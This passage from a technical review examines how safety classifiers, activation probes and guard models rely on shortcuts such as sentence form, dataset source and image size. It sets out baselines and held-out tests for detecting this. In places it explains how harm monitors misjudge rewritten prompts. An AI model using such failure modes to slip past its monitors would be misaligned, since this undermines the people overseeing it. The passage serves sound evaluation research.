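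General similarity can also miss a small cue in a long text. At least 12% of the movie reviews in the IMDB dataset contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", which gives away the label. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) groups reviews by the words that most influenced a trained classifier. In one group, 98% of the reviews contained such a rating, and that group held half of all the reviews with ratings. When the researchers grouped the reviews by their average word embeddings instead, the best group had only 16%. A neighbour baseline using those embeddings could easily miss the ratings, while a lexical baseline with short word sequences might catch them.

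One can also search for neighbours in the classifier's own activations. This helps explain the classifier, but it does not give an independent baseline. Two texts are close in activation space because the classifier processes them similarly, so its prediction for a text will usually match the labels of that text's neighbours, whether it relies on a shortcut or a sound rule.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, used neighbours in this way on natural language inference. They trained BERT, a language model, on 1,666 sentence pairs from SNLI. The model wrongly labelled a pair about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt as a contradiction. The four training pairs closest to it in BERT's activations all mentioned colours and were labelled "contradiction". A separate method for finding influential words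 also identified the colours. BERT got this pair right after training on additional pairs that people had edited to change the label. However, it made a new mistake on another pair, apparently because it had come to associate "not" with contradiction.

For the same reason, the high scores of kNNGuard's other component are not baseline scores. That component compares activations from a language model prompted to classify the text, and those activations may already contain the model's classification. On short texts in the task with passages and answers, it reached AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.992 with two language models, while sentence embeddings were near chance. All the short reference examples came from one of the benchmark's six sources. If most short test items did too, a cue specific to that source could explain part of the result.

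### Near-duplicates, templates and topics

Strong performance by a neighbour baseline is not enough to explain why similar items share a label. The test item may be almost a copy of a training item, both may come from the same template, or most items on their topic may have the same label in that dataset.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, built a question-answering baseline that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. One of their three datasets, Natural Questions, contained no exact duplicates, but 32.5% of a sample of its test questions had a paraphrase in the training data with the same answer. Most such paraphrases differed by only one or two words, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

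The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. BART is a language model trained to answer from memory, and Fusion-in-Decoder is a stronger system that looks up Wikipedia articles.

| System | All test questions | Paraphrase in training data | Only the answer in training data | Neither in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF neighbour | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
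| Embedding neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART's overall score is almost the same as the embedding neighbour's, and BART also fails almost completely on questions whose answers do not appear in the training data. Fusion-in-Decoder still answers about a third of those questions, so it must do more than recall training items. The neighbour baselines score zero on them because they can only return answers from the training data. A safety baseline would fall towards chance rather than to zero, because both of its labels occur in training.

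*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats two texts as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct elements, such as words, that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either text. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?" share 6 of their 8 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75 and a cut-off of 0.8 would miss them. The study therefore also keeps each rewritten prompt on the same side of the split as its original.

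Embeddings can find paraphrases that share few words. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for the steps of AI agents, uses them to find the nearest training instruction to each test instruction. In every benchmark, at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a nearest neighbour with a similarity below 0.90. That makes copying an unlikely explanation for the model's performance, but the training and test data could still share templates or topics.

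A template can be as simple as a standard opening. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, Ebert and colleagues found a cluster of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:". Such comments made up more than 1% of the test set. Comments like these can differ enough after the opening to pass a check for near-duplicates, but the opening still predicts the label.

Grouped splits handle such cases by keeping all related items together in either the training set or the test set. Ronchetti grouped answers by the passage they referred to, and removed any harmful-content test prompt that shared its first 200 characters with a reference prompt. Holding out a whole source goes further because it also removes the overlap in that source's templates and writing habits, including those nobody has identified.

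Topic can still help predict labels when no prompt appears in both the training and test data. Kadadekar kept all responses to the same prompt on one side of the split, but a predictor that saw only the prompts could still strongly predict whether the responses were safe. It fell to near chance on prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses. Grouping by prompt had removed copied prompts, but only this matched data removed the advantage of knowing that some topics usually lead to unsafe responses.

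An invented example shows how a tester could separate the explanations. The data contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Test data | Accuracy of the neighbour baseline | Cues that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 92% | near-duplicates, templates, topics |
| Near-duplicates removed | 84% | templates, topics |
| Whole sources held out | 66% | topics common to several sources |
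| Sources held out and topics matched | 52% | few |

Near-duplicates account for 8 points here, and features peculiar to a source account for up to 18 more. The remaining 14 points above near-chance performance come mostly from topic. These figures are approximate because each step also changes which items are in the test set, and holding out sources shrinks the training set, which the tester can limit by using training sets of equal size throughout. The tester should also run the safety classifier on the same four versions.

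### Fomin's test on 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the most detailed study of held-out sources in safety classification. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads). The classifiers were activation probes, mostly logistic regressions.

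Fomin first tested the probes with ordinary cross-validation, which divides all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Every dataset can therefore contribute prompts to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe trains on every dataset except one and classifies the prompts in the one left out. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this test, leaving 17 to hold out in turn.

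| Language model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with datasets held out | Gap reported by Fomin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(For the smallest model, the AUROCs in the table differ by 16.9 points rather than 16.5.) Under cross-validation, all four probes look almost perfect and nearly equal, although they differ considerably on unfamiliar datasets. Official test sets came from the same sources as the training data and were no better as a check; the AUROC for Llama was 0.997. On six datasets that had such test sets, the probe's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points higher when it was trained on data from the same dataset than when the whole dataset was left out of training.

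Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can take a shortcut on these 11 by recognizing the dataset and predicting its label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, or 96.6% with a different representation of the activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Prompts also resembled others from their own dataset more than prompts from elsewhere, so in an ordinary split a prompt's nearest neighbours would tend to come from the same dataset.

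Shortcuts don't account for all of the gap. Holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of one kind of attack, and a probe might reasonably fail on an attack it has never seen. When Fomin held out whole categories instead, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, which suggests that related examples in other datasets had helped. The held-out AUROC also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. The best threshold varied between datasets from 0.01 to 0.73, so scores from different probes may not be comparable, and pooling them could lower the AUROC even if each probe ranked its own dataset well.

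Duplicates affect the comparison in the other direction. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Holding out a dataset does not remove copies of its prompts from the others, so the held-out scores may be slightly too high. Fomin expects the gap to widen if these duplicates are removed.

To see what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses the activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable concept. For every feature $j$, Fomin compared its weight $w_j$ in the full probe with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$, and took the lowest ratio:

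$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 3%, even if it keeps its full weight in every other case. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were for Gemma (44%).

These shares depend heavily on the definition. For Llama, the share is 14% at a threshold of 30% and 56% at a threshold of 70%. At a threshold of 50%, it is 25% among the top 20 features and 43% among the top 200. Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. A feature that detects a genuine attack found in only one dataset would also lose its weight when that dataset is missing, so "dataset-dependent" is a safer description.

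Removing the 14 features from Llama's probe barely lowered its average AUROC, from 0.867 to 0.866, on held-out datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry the same information, and does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. The study gives strong evidence that random splits overstate how well these probes generalise, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap comes from shortcuts.

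### Neighbour methods in safety research

No published safety study appears to use a neighbour baseline to test a classifier for shortcuts. Safety researchers use neighbour search to check for copied data, as in StepGuard, or to classify prompts, as in kNNGuard. The evidence for the diagnostic use therefore comes mainly from the question-answering results of Lewis and colleagues and from the work of Rajani and colleagues with a model's own activations.

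Fomin's closest comparison is a rule that assigns a prompt to the class with the nearer average activations, adjusting for how widely the activations vary. With datasets held out, it classified 76.0% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. On LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, it caught 34.0%, compared with 71.4% for the regression. Resemblance to a typical malicious prompt was evidently not enough to catch most of these attacks. But both methods used the same activations, so this compares two probes.

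In content moderation, *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2023) compared a classifier that used three neighbours with logistic regression on embeddings that had also been adapted to the task. On a balanced training sample of insincere questions, growing from 100 to 1,000 examples, the neighbour classifier's average precision (how well it ranks positive items first) was 29.5 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for the regression. If the three neighbours counted equally, the neighbour classifier could output only four scores, which limits how well it can rank items. Its low result is therefore poor evidence that similar questions have different labels. A tester who wants a strong neighbour baseline should try more neighbours and larger training sets.

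### How good a neighbour baseline should be

With enough data, a neighbour baseline can be accurate even if the dataset contains no misleading cues. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, showed how accurate. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with the same information about each item. With unlimited training data, a baseline that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour has an error rate of at most

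$$2R(1-R)$$

If the lowest achievable error is 5%, the baseline's error is at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. A method that learns only where the training items are can therefore reach at least 90.5% accuracy, compared with 95% for the best possible classifier.

Suppose items like $x$ have the less common label with probability $r$. The best classifier always gives the more common label, so it is wrong with probability $r$. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to $x$, so its label is a second draw with the same probabilities. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens with probability $2r(1-r)$. Averaged over all items, this cannot exceed $2R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the average of $r$.

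The baseline's error rate reaches the upper limit when every item is equally uncertain. If 90% of the items are completely clear and the other 10% are a coin toss, the best classifier and the nearest neighbour both have an error rate of 5%.

Real datasets are finite, and in a representation with hundreds of dimensions the nearest training item may be quite different from the test item. The bound therefore does not predict how well a baseline will do with the 100 reference examples in kNNGuard. The value of $R$ also depends on the representation. If sentence embeddings lose the difference between a supported and an unsupported answer, the lowest achievable error could be close to 50%.

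The bound still means that a high score from a neighbour baseline is not enough to show that a guard model has taken a shortcut. Suppose the guard model is 93% accurate and a neighbour baseline trained on a million varied prompts is 91% accurate. The baseline could score this well because requests that really are alike usually deserve the same label, and with so many examples most new requests will have a close match. A shortcut would be more likely if the baseline's accuracy fell to 60% on prompts from new sources and the guard model's accuracy fell with it.

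## What a strong or a weak baseline shows about the classifier

If a neighbour baseline labels 91% of prompts correctly and a guard model labels 93% correctly, it is tempting to conclude that the guard model has learned little more than the baseline. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The baseline sees only surface cues.
2. The baseline scores about as well as the classifier.
3. Therefore the classifier relies on those cues.

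A classifier can match a simple baseline's score without relying on the same shortcut. In an invented test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, 95 of the harmful prompts are commands and 95 of the harmless ones are questions. One classifier flags every command and is right on 190 prompts. Another recognizes harm but misjudges ten prompts with unusual vocabulary, so it is also right on 190. Both match a baseline that uses only sentence form, but only the first classifier relies on it. On new prompts where commands are equally common in both groups, the first would fall to 50% accuracy, while the second would stay near 95%.

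A strong baseline shows that a predictor can score 95% on the test set without recognizing harm. A classifier's 95% on the same prompts is therefore no evidence that it recognizes harm. To determine how the classifier reached its score, the tester needs other evidence, such as an item-by-item comparison of the two predictors.

A classifier that scores clearly higher than a baseline isn't following the baseline's rule on every item. If the classifier is right on 98% of the items and the baseline on 84%, then on at least 14% of all items the classifier is right and the baseline is wrong. But the classifier may still be using better surface cues, such as word order or formatting that the baseline ignores.

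### Probes that learned the form of a request

The conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is invalid. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) began with a comparison of this kind, and its later experiments largely confirmed the suspicion that comparison raised. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

They tested activation probes on seven language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine that read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They combined one dataset of harmful requests with one dataset of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each, and held out 20% for testing. The baseline was a naive Bayes classifier that used single words, word pairs or three-word sequences, with the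 same training and test prompts.

The probes scored above 98% for every combination of model and dataset. Naive Bayes, using single words or word pairs, scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations. Wang and colleagues reasoned that probes that captured harmfulness should significantly outperform such a simple method. But a baseline above 95% leaves less than 5 points for any classifier to gain, however well it recognizes harm. Where naive Bayes scored 84%, the probes outperformed it by at least 14 points. Wang and colleagues were suitably cautious at this stage, writing that the result suggests the probes "may rely on surface-level patterns".

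Stronger evidence came from datasets the probes were not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, from one of two sets of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless collection, as safe, but they caught only 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench. Larger language models did not help. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training data, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 42% of AdvBench, while the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 17%.

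Sentence form would explain much of this collapse. If the harmful training prompts are questions and the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can learn that questions are unsafe. It will then label most of AdvBench safe, because most of its harmful requests are phrased as instructions. (In WildGuard's training data, by contrast, questions were mostly safe.) A badly placed threshold could also contribute. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe could miss nearly all of them and still score them higher for harm than harmless prompts. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

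The next experiment separated a prompt's form from its harmfulness more directly. Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca or Dolly. They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should label these rewrites harmless. Across three language models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of the rewrites.

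GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their sentence form as well. The table gives the percentage that the probes trained with Alpaca labelled correctly.

| Test prompts | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, original | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| AdvBench, harmless rewrites | 24.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| AdvBench, rewrites paraphrased | 82.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 |
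| HarmBench, original | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench, harmless rewrites | 24.5 | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| HarmBench, rewrites paraphrased | 90.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The rewrites and their paraphrases are both meant to be harmless, so a classifier that judged harm should treat them alike. The probes flagged most of the rewrites but few of the paraphrases. This is much better evidence of reliance on form than the matched scores are, because the verdicts changed with the form of the requests while their harmlessness stayed the same. This assumes that GPT-4o followed its instructions. The paraphrases may also have picked up the style of Alpaca, whose instructions a language model wrote, but a probe that reacted to this would still be reacting to style. A useful control would be to paraphrase the original harmful requests in the same way. If the probes didn't flag those either, harm could play little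 part in their verdicts.

Wang and colleagues also ran the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process, and found false-positive rates of 40% to 80%. They attribute these errors to trigger words, which is plausible, but sentence form could also have contributed, since many XSTest prompts are short questions. Running the probes on equally short safe questions without trigger words would separate the two effects.

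Sentence form was enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the probes' training data, because every harmful prompt came from one source and every harmless prompt from another. None of the harmless prompts was written in the style of AdvBench, so a probe that had learned to recognize that style made almost no errors. As with the pictures of stars and moons, nothing in the data favoured the intended rule.

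For this reason, Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that superficial pattern-learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". When they replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network, the probes still labelled only about 23% to 30% of the rewrites correctly. Probes on three different layers, and on language models without instruction training, failed similarly on new data. Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, scored 94% to 98% on familiar data. But all these experiments used the same kind of training data, so they don't establish what a probe would learn from harmful and harmless prompts written in the same form, which Kramár and colleagues try to provide with their hard negatives. Fomin's probes, trained on many datasets at once, held up much better on datasets left out of training. The two studies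 used different data and measures, but the difference suggests that a collapse like the one on HarmBench is not inevitable.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether prompts were safe, without training a probe. The models labelled 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding.

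This conclusion does not account for the problem raised at the start of the paper. Naive Bayes had scored almost as well on data of this kind, so the argument from matched accuracy would also give reason to suspect the prompted judges of relying on a shortcut. There is less reason to suspect them than the probes, since nobody had trained them to separate AdvBench from Alpaca. But the reported test covers only the original prompts. Running the judges on the harmless rewrites would have been more informative, because a judge that relied on sentence form would have flagged many of them.

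### Image size in a benchmark of dangerous situations

In the next case, the baseline matched strong classifiers that show no sign of using the cue it relies on. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks for models that read both images and text. One benchmark, MSSBench chat, contains 600 pairs of cases that have the same request but different photographs. For example, a user might ask for camera settings to photograph moving trains while standing above a rail yard in one picture and on the track in the other. The model has to decide whether the request is safe in the situation shown.

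The request is identical within each pair, so a model that ignores the photograph can do no better than chance. But the photographs differ in more than their content. The benchmark's safe pictures come from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, while the unsafe ones come from the web, where images are often larger. Barrios and Barrios found that the rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" labels 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly, including 93.0% of the safe cases and 71.7% of the unsafe ones.

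To check that the cut-off was not just a lucky choice, they also split the data in half 200 times, each time choosing the best cut-off on one half and scoring it on the other. The chosen cut-off was 640 pixels in 197 of the splits, and the average accuracy on the other half was again 82.3%.

Barrios and Barrios then gave the cases to seven commercial models and told them to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The rule tied two of the models and beat four. To test the models without the cue, they built a corrected split, a subset of 88 pairs in which the two images are similar in size. The table gives the accuracy on the original cases and the corrected split, in percent.

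| Predictor | All 1,200 cases | Corrected split (176 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Image-size rule | 82.3 | 50.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8 | 66.5 |

Matching a baseline's accuracy doesn't show that a classifier uses the same cue. Muse Spark, a model from Meta, labelled 982 of the 1,200 cases correctly, and the size rule labelled 988 correctly. When image size no longer predicts the label, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%, but Muse Spark's stays at 81.8%. The other models also score about the same as before or better, except GPT-6.1 Sol, which drops 3.2 points. These scores give no sign that the models used image size to judge danger.

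The split is too small to rule out some reliance. Suppose a model decides a share $q$ of the cases by image size and judges the rest equally well on both sets. Its accuracy should then fall by

$$q\,(0.823-0.500)=0.323\,q$$

A model that always used size would lose 32 points, which would be obvious even on 176 cases. A model that used size for a fifth of the cases would lose only 6.5 points. That drop could go unnoticed, because an accuracy of 81.8% on 176 cases has a sampling error of about 6 points either way. Sampling error also affects the ranking of the models. Barrios and Barrios statistically compared five models on the split (all but the two Claude models) and could not distinguish differences of 4.5 points or less from chance.

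Matching the images for size also left some differences between their sources. Barrios and Barrios had trained a logistic regression on properties of the image files, including dimensions, file size and compression quality, and it reached an AUROC of 0.879 on the full dataset. They first selected 142 pairs whose longest sides differed by at most 20%, then kept the 88 in which this classifier did not clearly favour the unsafe image. Because they chose the pairs this way, the classifier naturally did badly on them. When they retrained it within the split, it reached 0.597, so a weak signal remained. COCO and web images could also still differ in photographic style.

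Two further checks support the main result. Barrios and Barrios examined safe and unsafe cases separately, and none of the five models was clearly less accurate on cases where the size rule is wrong. For four smaller open models, they also placed every picture in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel frame, so that all images had the same size. The AUROC of the two best models on this benchmark hardly changed, from 0.859 to 0.846 and from 0.860 to 0.853. Surprisingly, one of the weaker models improved from 0.658 to 0.754, mostly on cases where size had agreed with the label, so the frame evidently does more than remove the size cue.

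The findings are part of what Barrios and Barrios call a Benchmark Card, a set of seven measurements to publish with a benchmark. Two measure how well a predictor does without access to the scene, using only the image file's properties or only the request. A third identifies any file property or division of the data that determines the label, and a fourth lists any controlled subset on which the known cues no longer work. The other three concern the models' scores: how much they depend on the situation, whether models rank danger better than they label it, and how well a threshold set without labels works when unsafe cases become rare.

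Users of MSSBench chat would learn from such a card that a score of 82% can come from image size, but not which models got their scores that way.

### Why a cue in the data may go unused

A classifier can rely on a cue only if its input contains that cue. The model receives only the decoded image, so its input excludes some of the file properties in the audit, such as numeric compression quality and file size in bytes. A baseline that uses these properties can be a good test of the benchmark, but it has information that the classifier lacks. Image dimensions are a less clear case, since many systems resize images before the model receives them.

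To rely on the cue, the classifier must also have had some opportunity to learn it. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on the data in which sentence form separated harmful from harmless prompts. The commercial models worked from instructions, and unless their developers had trained them on MSSBench or on data with the same fault, they had little opportunity to learn to treat large pictures as a sign of danger. A strong baseline therefore gives more reason to suspect a shortcut in a classifier trained on data with the same cue than in a prompted judge that encounters the cue only in the test.

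A classifier trained on such data may still not rely on the cue. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested this on ten datasets whose items have two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis or a passage and a question. To test a model trained on both parts, they replaced one part of an item with the corresponding part of another item chosen at random. The two parts are then almost always unrelated, so a model that uses both should usually change its answer.

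On MNLI, another dataset of premises and hypotheses, the best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Full models trained on this dataset changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases, so they often ignored the premise. On three reading-comprehension datasets, the baselines beat the most common answer by a wider margin, 32 to 71 points, yet the full models changed their answers in more than 95% of cases. In these results, a stronger baseline did not indicate that the full model relied more on the shortcut.

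Nearly all the full models were attentive when the baselines were less than 10 points better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues therefore consider a weak baseline a fairly good sign that the full model is attentive, and a strong one uninformative. However, a model that uses the shortcut of only checking whether the two parts share words would also appear attentive in their test, because it would change its answer when the parts become unrelated.

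Accuracy and reliance can even increase together. GPT-3, an older language model, became more accurate as Elazar and colleagues added worked examples to its prompt, but on MNLI the share of answers it changed fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three sets of them.

### What a weak baseline leaves open

A baseline near chance is reassuring only about the cues it uses. Image size would not have suggested a problem on the other five benchmarks that Barrios and Barrios audited. The table compares the best size rule for each benchmark with the best result that any of 14 open models achieved from the request without an image.

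| Benchmark | Always the more common label | Best image-size rule | Request alone (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 50.0% | 82.3% | 0.500 |
| MSSBench embodied | 50.0% | 51.3% | 0.718 |
| VSCBench | 50.0% | 51.3% | 0.500 |
| ASIMOV | 50.9% | 52.8% | 0.758 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO, merged | 57.8% | 58.2% | 0.760 |
| HoliSafe | 51.3% | 56.1% | 0.914 |

The request-only score is exactly 0.500 for MSSBench chat and VSCBench because the safe and unsafe cases have the same requests. On the other four, a tester who tried only image size would have missed that the wording of the request predicts the label fairly well or very well.

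HoliSafe shows how serious such an omission can be. In the cases that Barrios and Barrios used, the image and the request are each safe on their own and only their combination can be dangerous, so a model should need both. Yet one model reached an AUROC of 0.914 from the requests alone, and seven of the 14 did better without the image than with it. A high score on HoliSafe is therefore poor evidence that a model can judge images, although relying on the request isn't a shortcut in the same sense as relying on image size, because reading the request is legitimate.

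On MSSBench embodied, which uses simulated scenes, wording also appears to affect how models perform. In 230 of its 380 pairs, the safe and unsafe cases have different instructions. On these pairs, 12 of the 14 models reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.82, and ten models scored even higher without the picture. On the 150 pairs with identical instructions, no model exceeded 0.60. The two groups contain different scenes, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but near-chance scores without the text cue are concerning. The image-size rule labelled at most 51.3% of the cases correctly, so its results did not reveal this possible dependence on wording.

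The merged MOSSBench and SIUO data have a different fault, which is that an item's source reveals its label. All 300 items in one part of MOSSBench are safe, while the 244 items in its other part and all 167 items from SIUO are unsafe. The best size rule beats always guessing the most common label by only 0.4 points, but this weak baseline again rules out only the cue it uses, which is size.

### Cues that exist only in combination

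The obvious response to these failures is to run more baselines, one for each part of the input or each suspected cue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that even this can miss a simple pattern. They modified SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, by adding one code word to each sentence. The premise received A, C or E, and the hypothesis received B, D or F. Together, the two words gave away whether the premise made the hypothesis true, false or neither:

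| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | neither | false |
| C | false | true | neither |
| E | neither | false | true |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so seeing only an A in the premise or only a B in the hypothesis gives no information about the label. In the extreme case where the items contain only these nine combinations, a baseline that reads one part cannot beat chance, but a model that reads both can label every item correctly by memorizing the table, without understanding the sentences.

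Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the original data. A language model trained only on the hypotheses labelled 70.1% of them correctly. Adding the last noun of each premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. With the full premise and hypothesis, the model scored 88.3%.

One of the examples it gained had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the added word was "camera". A camera wouldn't normally contradict a crying boy, but in the most similar training items, children were smiling at cameras and the label was "contradiction". Neither a list of suspicious hypothesis words nor a baseline trained on hypotheses could have exposed this association. The association has some basis, since people tend to smile for photographs, but a model that relies on it hasn't compared the two sentences.

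The same thing could happen in safety data. Two teams might collect chatbot responses to train a guard model. The first team's prompts are all questions, and it gets safe responses from a chatbot that always opens with "Sure" and unsafe ones from a chatbot that never does. The second team's prompts are all commands, and it uses the same chatbots the other way round. When someone merges the two collections, "Sure" is equally common in safe and unsafe responses.

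| Prompt | Response opens with "Sure" | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | yes | 50 | 0 |
| Question | no | 0 | 50 |
| Command | yes | 0 | 50 |
| Command | no | 50 | 0 |

Half of the responses to questions are unsafe, as are half of the responses to commands, half of the responses that open with "Sure", and half of those that don't. The LMI of "Sure" is therefore zero for both labels, and naive Bayes gives it no weight. Logistic regression does no better, because it adds one weight for the question and one for "Sure", and both weights are zero in the best fit. If everything else about the responses were balanced, the lexical baselines would score 50%. The data would also meet the strict standard that Gardner and colleagues set for single words.

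A guard model that can combine the two cues could still score 100% by learning that "Sure" indicates a safe reply after a question and an unsafe one after a command. In use, it would then flag a harmless recipe because the user had written "Give me a recipe" and the chatbot had replied "Sure". Yet the baseline's score of 50% and the guard model's score of 100% would look like ideal evidence that the guard model had understood the task.

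A baseline that also combines features can catch this pattern. A decision tree with two levels of splits would solve the example completely, as would a logistic regression with an extra feature for "question and 'Sure' together". But it is hard to know which features to combine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs, and a search through all of them would find many that predict the labels by coincidence. A neighbour baseline doesn't need a list of pairs, but it would probably miss this one, because the prompt's topic usually affects similarity much more than the first word of the response does.

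Holding out a whole source works better here. A guard model trained only on the first team's data could learn that "Sure" means safe, and that rule would be wrong every time on the second team's data. If both teams had used the same chatbot for the safe examples and the same one for the unsafe examples, the rule would have passed the held-out test too, but a simple lexical baseline would have found it.

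## Where the baseline and the annotators disagree

A tester can find out whether a classifier and a baseline are wrong on the same items by looking at the conflict set, the test items on which the baseline's output differs from the recorded label. Their accuracy scores alone don't show this. A classifier that follows the baseline's cue and one that judges harm the way the annotators did give opposite answers in the conflict set and the same answers on all other items.

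Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts. A lexical baseline labels 850 of them correctly, and the other 150 form the conflict set. A guard model labels 920 correctly and makes 80 errors, 60 of them in the conflict set. If its errors were independent of the baseline's, about 15% of them, or 12, would fall there.

| | Guard model right | Guard model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 830 | 20 | 850 |
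| Baseline wrong (conflict set) | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The guard model's error rate is 40% inside the conflict set (60 of 150) and 2.4% outside it (20 of 850). We would expect a gap like this if the guard model relied on the same words as the baseline.

But with only two labels, every error the guard model makes in the conflict set matches the baseline's output. If the recorded label is "safe" and the baseline's output is "unsafe", the guard model's only possible wrong answer is "unsafe". A guard model that misjudged 60 difficult prompts for reasons unrelated to their vocabulary could therefore produce the same table. With more labels, the choice of wrong answer would be informative. If a classifier with five categories, like Baszta, repeatedly chose the same wrong category as its baseline, difficulty alone would be a less likely explanation.

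The conflict set also contains items without any misleading cue. For example, most of the "kill" rule's errors were unsafe prompts without the word, which the rule labelled safe by default. If the baseline outputs probabilities, the tester can look separately at its confident errors, such as a safe prompt that it rated 95% likely to be unsafe. A guard model that relies on the same words should have its highest error rate on these items.

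### Error consistency

Error consistency expresses the overlap as a single number. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed it to compare image-recognition networks with people. It starts from the share of items on which two predictors are both right or both wrong, and corrects this for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

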